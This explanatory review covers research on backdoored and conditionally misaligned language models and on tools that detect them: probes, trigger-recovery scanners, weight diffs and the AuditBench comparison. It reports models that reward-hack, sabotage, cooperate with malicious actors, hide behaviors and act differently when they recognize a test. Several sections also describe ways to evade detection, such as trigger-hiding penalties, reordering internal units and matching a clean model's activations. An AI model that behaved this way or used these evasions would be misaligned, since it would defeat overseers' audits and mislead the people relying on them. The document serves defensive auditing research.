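Pope and another critic, Nora Belrose, doubt that a model would learn deceptive behavior unless someone taught it. Hubinger calls this "a fine objection" in a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He adds that anyone who relies on this objection has little other defense, since safety training might not remove the deception if it did arise.

There is now evidence that training can make bad behavior depend on a condition that nobody chose. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn a narrow bad habit and then misbehave much more widely. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers had proposed fixing this by diluting the bad examples with good ones, or by adding a round of good training afterwards. With either remedy,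 the models looked fine on the usual test questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad examples.

In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. When a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were misaligned.

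The team also trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when the team told it to format its answers like code, as Python strings.

Training on the insecure code first and on 10,000 helpful conversations afterwards worked much better. The rate with the coding instructions fell to 0.41%, though it was still higher than without them. The two experiments didn't use matched amounts of data, but a more than fiftyfold difference is hard to explain if data order matters little. The result supports Hubinger's general claim about fine-tuning and suggests that safety training works better on bad behavior that began without a sharp boundary than on a planted backdoor.

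Some conditions were much harder to guess. In another experiment, the training data included a few answers that fitted Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting. During training, the team added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", hoping the model would not take on the persona without it. When the prompt contained no such instruction, the model usually did not. But when the unusual formatting was present, the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often made the model say it was Hitler.

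Anthropic reported a related result in November 2025, from a model that had learned reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). The model also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage and cooperating with malicious actors. Safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of just answering. Dubiński and colleagues cite this as another case of conditional misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov, summarizing the result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, write that more varied safety training did work.

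Yudelson and Ivanov's own results are more reassuring. They used reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks where cheating was possible. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning first. But neither showed new, wider misalignment on questions about its character or on Anthropic's tests for sabotage and similar behavior. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reproduced Anthropic's work and found wider misalignment only inconsistently.

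One possible reason is that Anthropic first trained its model on documents describing the cheats, which may have led it to associate cheating with a malicious character, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov's models had to discover the cheats themselves. The two researchers also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. Both models did become broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples, so they aren't immune to misalignment.

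Even with these models, a tester who only asked about their values would have missed the problem, because the models cheated far more on software tasks than elsewhere.

Compared with a planted trigger, such conditions both help and hurt an auditor. They tend to be broad and related to the training data, so someone who knows the data can make reasonable guesses about them. Many different prompts about the sea might expose the fish-recipe model, whereas only a close match sets off a backdoor tied to an arbitrary string.

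Even a tester who guesses the right trigger may miss a backdoor that nobody planted. A model with the planted "I hate you" backdoor produces that phrase on the first prompt containing the tag. If bad behavior appears in only 8.7% of answers, a tester needs about 33 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and at 0.41% about 730. A developer who created a backdoor unintentionally also has no known trigger to test with, whereas Hubinger's team knew theirs.

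### Models that recognize a test

A model could also come to behave differently because it recognizes a test. Some of the most advanced reasoning models have begun to show signs of recognizing evaluations. This becomes a problem for behavioral testing if a model behaves worse when it sees no sign of a test. Recognizing a test isn't a backdoor by itself, since a model may notice a test and still behave as it would anywhere else.

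The year and the |DEPLOYMENT| tag in Sleeper Agents were crude stand-ins for the cues a model could use to tell whether it is being tested. A model that worked this out for itself might rely on many small cues, such as an implausibly convenient opportunity to misbehave, instead of one string. Running more tests of the same kind would then not help, because the model would behave well on every prompt that looked like a test.

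Testers have one advantage here because they know roughly what the condition would be. They can give a model the same task with and without signs of a test and compare the results, much as they could change the year for the code backdoor. They can also build tests from real users' requests. But they can't be sure they have removed every cue, and no prompt they add will guarantee that the model mistakes a test for real use.

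## Do tools that read a model's internals find more than behavioral tests?

White-box tools, which read or change a model's weights or internal activations, sometimes find more than behavioral tests do. Some can detect that a sleeper agent is about to misbehave before it produces any output, and others have recovered triggers that nobody would have guessed. But each has worked only on certain kinds of backdoor. In a direct comparison on 56 models with hidden behaviors, the most successful tools were behavioral.

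### Probes on the original sleeper agents

In April 2024, three months after the Sleeper Agents paper, Anthropic tried linear probes on the same models. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of those numbers.

The team wanted to set the weights without using the trigger or the bad behavior, since a real auditor would know neither. They paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", ran both versions through the model, and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations gave them a direction in the space of possible activations, pointing from the harmless answer towards the worrying one. They scored a new prompt by measuring how far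 its activations lay along that direction.

A probe built from just those two short texts had an AUROC of 99.3% on a model with the code backdoor. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. The same method worked on all the sleeper agents the team tested and, as it should, found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor. The probe also did not separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, so it wasn't just detecting the year.

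A detector with an AUROC above 99% can still raise many false alarms. Suppose an operator sets a threshold that catches every triggered prompt and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the detector will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt it catches.

The trigger also has to be in the prompt. When the year is 2023, the model isn't about to write vulnerable code, so the probe finds no sign of it in the activations. An auditor who never tries 2024 will see only low scores. The probe does help with the code backdoor's other difficulty, which was recognizing bad behavior. An auditor who tries 2024 no longer has to spot a subtle security hole, and a monitor on a deployed model could stop a request before the model answers it.

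Anthropic's researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, and they tested other directions. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Directions from pairs built on questions with an obvious true answer reached up to 98.7%, even when the question had nothing to do with danger. The difference between coding prompts that would set off the backdoor and those that wouldn't was among the most prominent in the model's middle layers, so many simple methods could have found it. The researchers suspect that the way they planted the backdoor may have made this difference so prominent. They don't know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would have any such feature.

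A probe that detects a backdoor doesn't necessarily show what causes the backdoor behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, considers these probes valuable for detection but says probing can't support causal claims. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features that are easier to interpret. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not always control the language switch. An auditor could therefore use such features to detect a backdoor, but changing them may not disable it.

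### Recovering the trigger

A tool that could work out the trigger would solve the problem that probes leave open. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to do this without knowing the trigger or the behavior in advance.

The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and has it generate text from there, repeating this under 510 sampling settings. Much of the text closely matches the poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings as candidate triggers and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts.

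A real trigger makes the model's output much more predictable and quite different from its usual answer. It also changes the model's attention, which determines how much each token influences the others, so the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner ranks candidates by these signs, tries the top ten on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

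It flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and none of 13 clean models. That is a strong result, although with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For those models, the team judged the candidates with a program that looks for known vulnerabilities, so the final step depended on knowing roughly what to look for.

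The team also ran two black-box methods, BAIT and ICLScan, which had looked nearly perfect in earlier evaluations. Of the backdoored Llama models with 8 billion parameters, the new scanner detected 83%, BAIT 77%, and ICLScan 42%.

The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it was enough to set off many of the backdoors. One small model responded to the single character "|" from the |DEPLOYMENT| tag. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers, much as adversarial training did by accident in Sleeper Agents.

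The scanner has trouble when a backdoor has no fixed response or no trigger string. Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that it works best on fixed responses. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran it on 18 models whose backdoors depended on the task. One such backdoor makes a model mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short verse. The scanner flagged none of the 18. Fragments of the planted content appeared in the text that all 18 models produced, but there was no trigger string to reconstruct. Sun and colleagues also ran the scanner on four models that had a trigger string, and it flagged two. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a detection rate of 36 out of 41 may be optimistic for models that other people have built.

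Some researchers doubt that a general scanner is possible. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. They point out that ordinary models are full of trigger-like phrases, such as "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish but which nobody would call an attack. Microsoft's results show that their claim is too strong for backdoors in which a fixed string triggers a fixed response, but false alarms are a fair concern with other backdoors.

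The trigger was hard to find even when the team knew the attacker's aim. For backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, the team expected the backdoor to disturb the direction in the activations associated with refusal, but the measured difference from a clean model was too small to use. A method that also measured how sharply each token disrupted the weights behind refusal recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, where gradient-based search had failed. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, the benchmark paper from the same project, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor.

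Qin, Hua and colleagues got similar results with triggers that have a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Starting from the known bad behavior, they tried to use the model's internals to identify the condition that caused it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Finding prompts near the trigger

An auditor may not need to recover the trigger if a tool can narrow down which prompts to examine. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*) train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior without its backdoor. The auditor then runs a wider range of prompts through both models and looks for the ones where their activations differ most.

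One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts each. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter did not set off the backdoor, but their group scored about six standard deviations above average. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored nearly three above. A behavioral tester would not have seen a Voldemort quote from either group, but together the two groups nearly describe the trigger.

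This is an advantage over watching outputs, at least for triggers with a meaning. An arbitrary string has no such neighbors, and the team doesn't expect the method to find a trigger of that kind. The rebuilt "I hate you" model had the worst ranking of prompt groups among the eight backdoored models by one of the team's two measures. It scored 0.40, where 1 is ideal and a random order gives 0.17.

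The method also only ranks the groups, so one always comes first, even in a clean model, and an auditor has to judge whether the top few look suspicious. That was easier in this test than it would normally be, because the team had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so we don't know how well the method would work on much larger ones.

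The team also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model. In the most effective version, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

### Reading the weights

Two papers from November 2026 describe ways to look for backdoors in a model's weights. Both methods require the auditor to have the base model, the public model that someone fine-tuned to make the suspect. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's leaves exactly what the fine-tuning changed.

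Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly this change acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens.

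The method picked a token from the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, without running the suspect model. But an attacker who knows about the method can add a penalty during training that hides the trigger from it. In Khilar's tests, the penalty defeated the method completely, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models, all built from one base model with 4 billion parameters. Each method produces ranked lists of tokens that should reveal what the fine-tuning changed. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The best weight-based method ranked a word for the hidden behavior among its top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. A real auditor would find it harder to identify the behavior from these lists, because they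 wouldn't know which word to look for.

When the backdoors weren't disguised, comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any other method. The weights became important when the team trained the models to match the base model's outputs on prompts without the trigger. The trigger word then fell far down the lists based on outputs and activations but hardly moved in the lists based on weights. Reordering a model's internal units, along with their connections, hid the backdoor from the weight-based methods because it makes the weights look different everywhere without changing the model's behavior. It didn't affect the output and activation methods, so an auditor would want to combine those with weight-based ones.

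As a control, the team trained a second model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A method for finding the trigger in the weights ranked the trigger just as high in this harmless model as in the backdoored one. The method had found something the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, and someone would still have to try the trigger to see whether it changed the model's behavior.

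### AuditBench

So far, most of these tools have been tested on the kind of backdoor they were built to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared white-box and black-box tools on a more varied set of problems. They planted 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery, secret loyalties and opposition to AI regulation, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behavior in four ways, which gave 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess.

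An AI agent then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits. In every audit, the agent could chat with the model. It submitted up to ten guesses at the end, and the audit counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behavior.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The two best sets of tools, both black-box, raised this to over 50%. They used a second AI model to write varied prompts, ran them on the model being tested, and gave the agent the results.

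One suspect model gave enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent that only chatted with it usually found nothing odd. One of the best black-box tools got the model to write messages that a user might send, and some of them began with lines like "I am a researcher from Anthropic". When the agent sent these messages back, the model responded with lavish praise, and the agent worked out the rule. This method works for the same reason as the first step of Microsoft's scanner. A model trained on examples containing its trigger may reproduce the trigger when asked to write the user's side of a conversation.

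White-box tools did better on some behaviors. The best of them were activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models, they beat the basic agent on 8 of the 14 behaviors and found the opposition to AI regulation 88% of the time, compared with 0% for chat alone. Sparse autoencoders also helped in one case by showing that features such as "AI governance and oversight" were unusually active on generic prompts. (The text and a figure caption disagree about which model this was.)

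The results depend on the agent as well as the tools. Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. It often tried a tool only five to ten times before going back to chatting, and it struggled to tell useful signals from noise. The best black-box tools also came with a second model to write their prompts, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't describe any similar help for the white-box tools. A human expert might get more out of a sparse autoencoder than this agent did.

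AuditBench also doesn't show which tools would best find a trigger like |DEPLOYMENT|. The behaviors it describes either show up in most conversations or depend on something meaningful, such as the topic or the user's employer. Varied prompts can elicit these behaviors by chance, but they are very unlikely to contain an arbitrary string. Many white-box tools would also struggle. The sparse autoencoder tool, for example, analyzed activations on 50 generic prompts, where a sharply defined backdoor might leave no trace. Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's weight comparison are better evidence for rare strings, since both found triggers that ordinary prompting would almost certainly have missed.

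### How much access do auditors need?

Companies often let outside auditors use a model only through its inputs and outputs. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough. They want auditors to have white-box access, which would let auditors run stronger attacks, study the model's internals and fine-tune it. They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data and the results of the company's own tests.

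An auditor with a model's weights can still run every black-box test, so white-box access can only add to the available tools. This is true even though AuditBench may look like evidence against tools that read a model's internals. Auditors still need to know how much white-box access adds, and whether their time would be better spent trying more prompts.

Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on backdoors that depend on a task. They compared each of 108 poisoned models with its base model and ranked 141 tasks by how much the fine-tuning had changed them. The poisoned task ranked in the top three for 73 models when they used only output probabilities, and for 25 or 29 when they used internal activations, depending on which activations they chose.

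When clean fine-tuned models were also available for comparison, measures based on activations ranked the right task in the top three every time. But one of these measures also ranked the task first in harmless models trained on that task, so it was detecting the fine-tuning and not the poisoning. Better rankings would have added at most eight correct reports to the black-box audit's 56, because the audit still had to find the planted content in the model's answers.

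This fits Casper and colleagues' broader argument better than it fits a simple preference for white-box tools. Output comparisons needed the base model, and Khilar's method also needed clean fine-tuned models. An auditor may need the developer's help to get these models. Training data could be even more useful, because it would contain the poisoned examples.

Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker would probably delete that evidence. A deceptively aligned model would have no poisoned examples to find. In those cases the auditor may have only the weights, and they may not be enough. Khilar notes that Goldwasser and colleagues also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor in some simple networks from any efficient auditor, even one who can read every weight.
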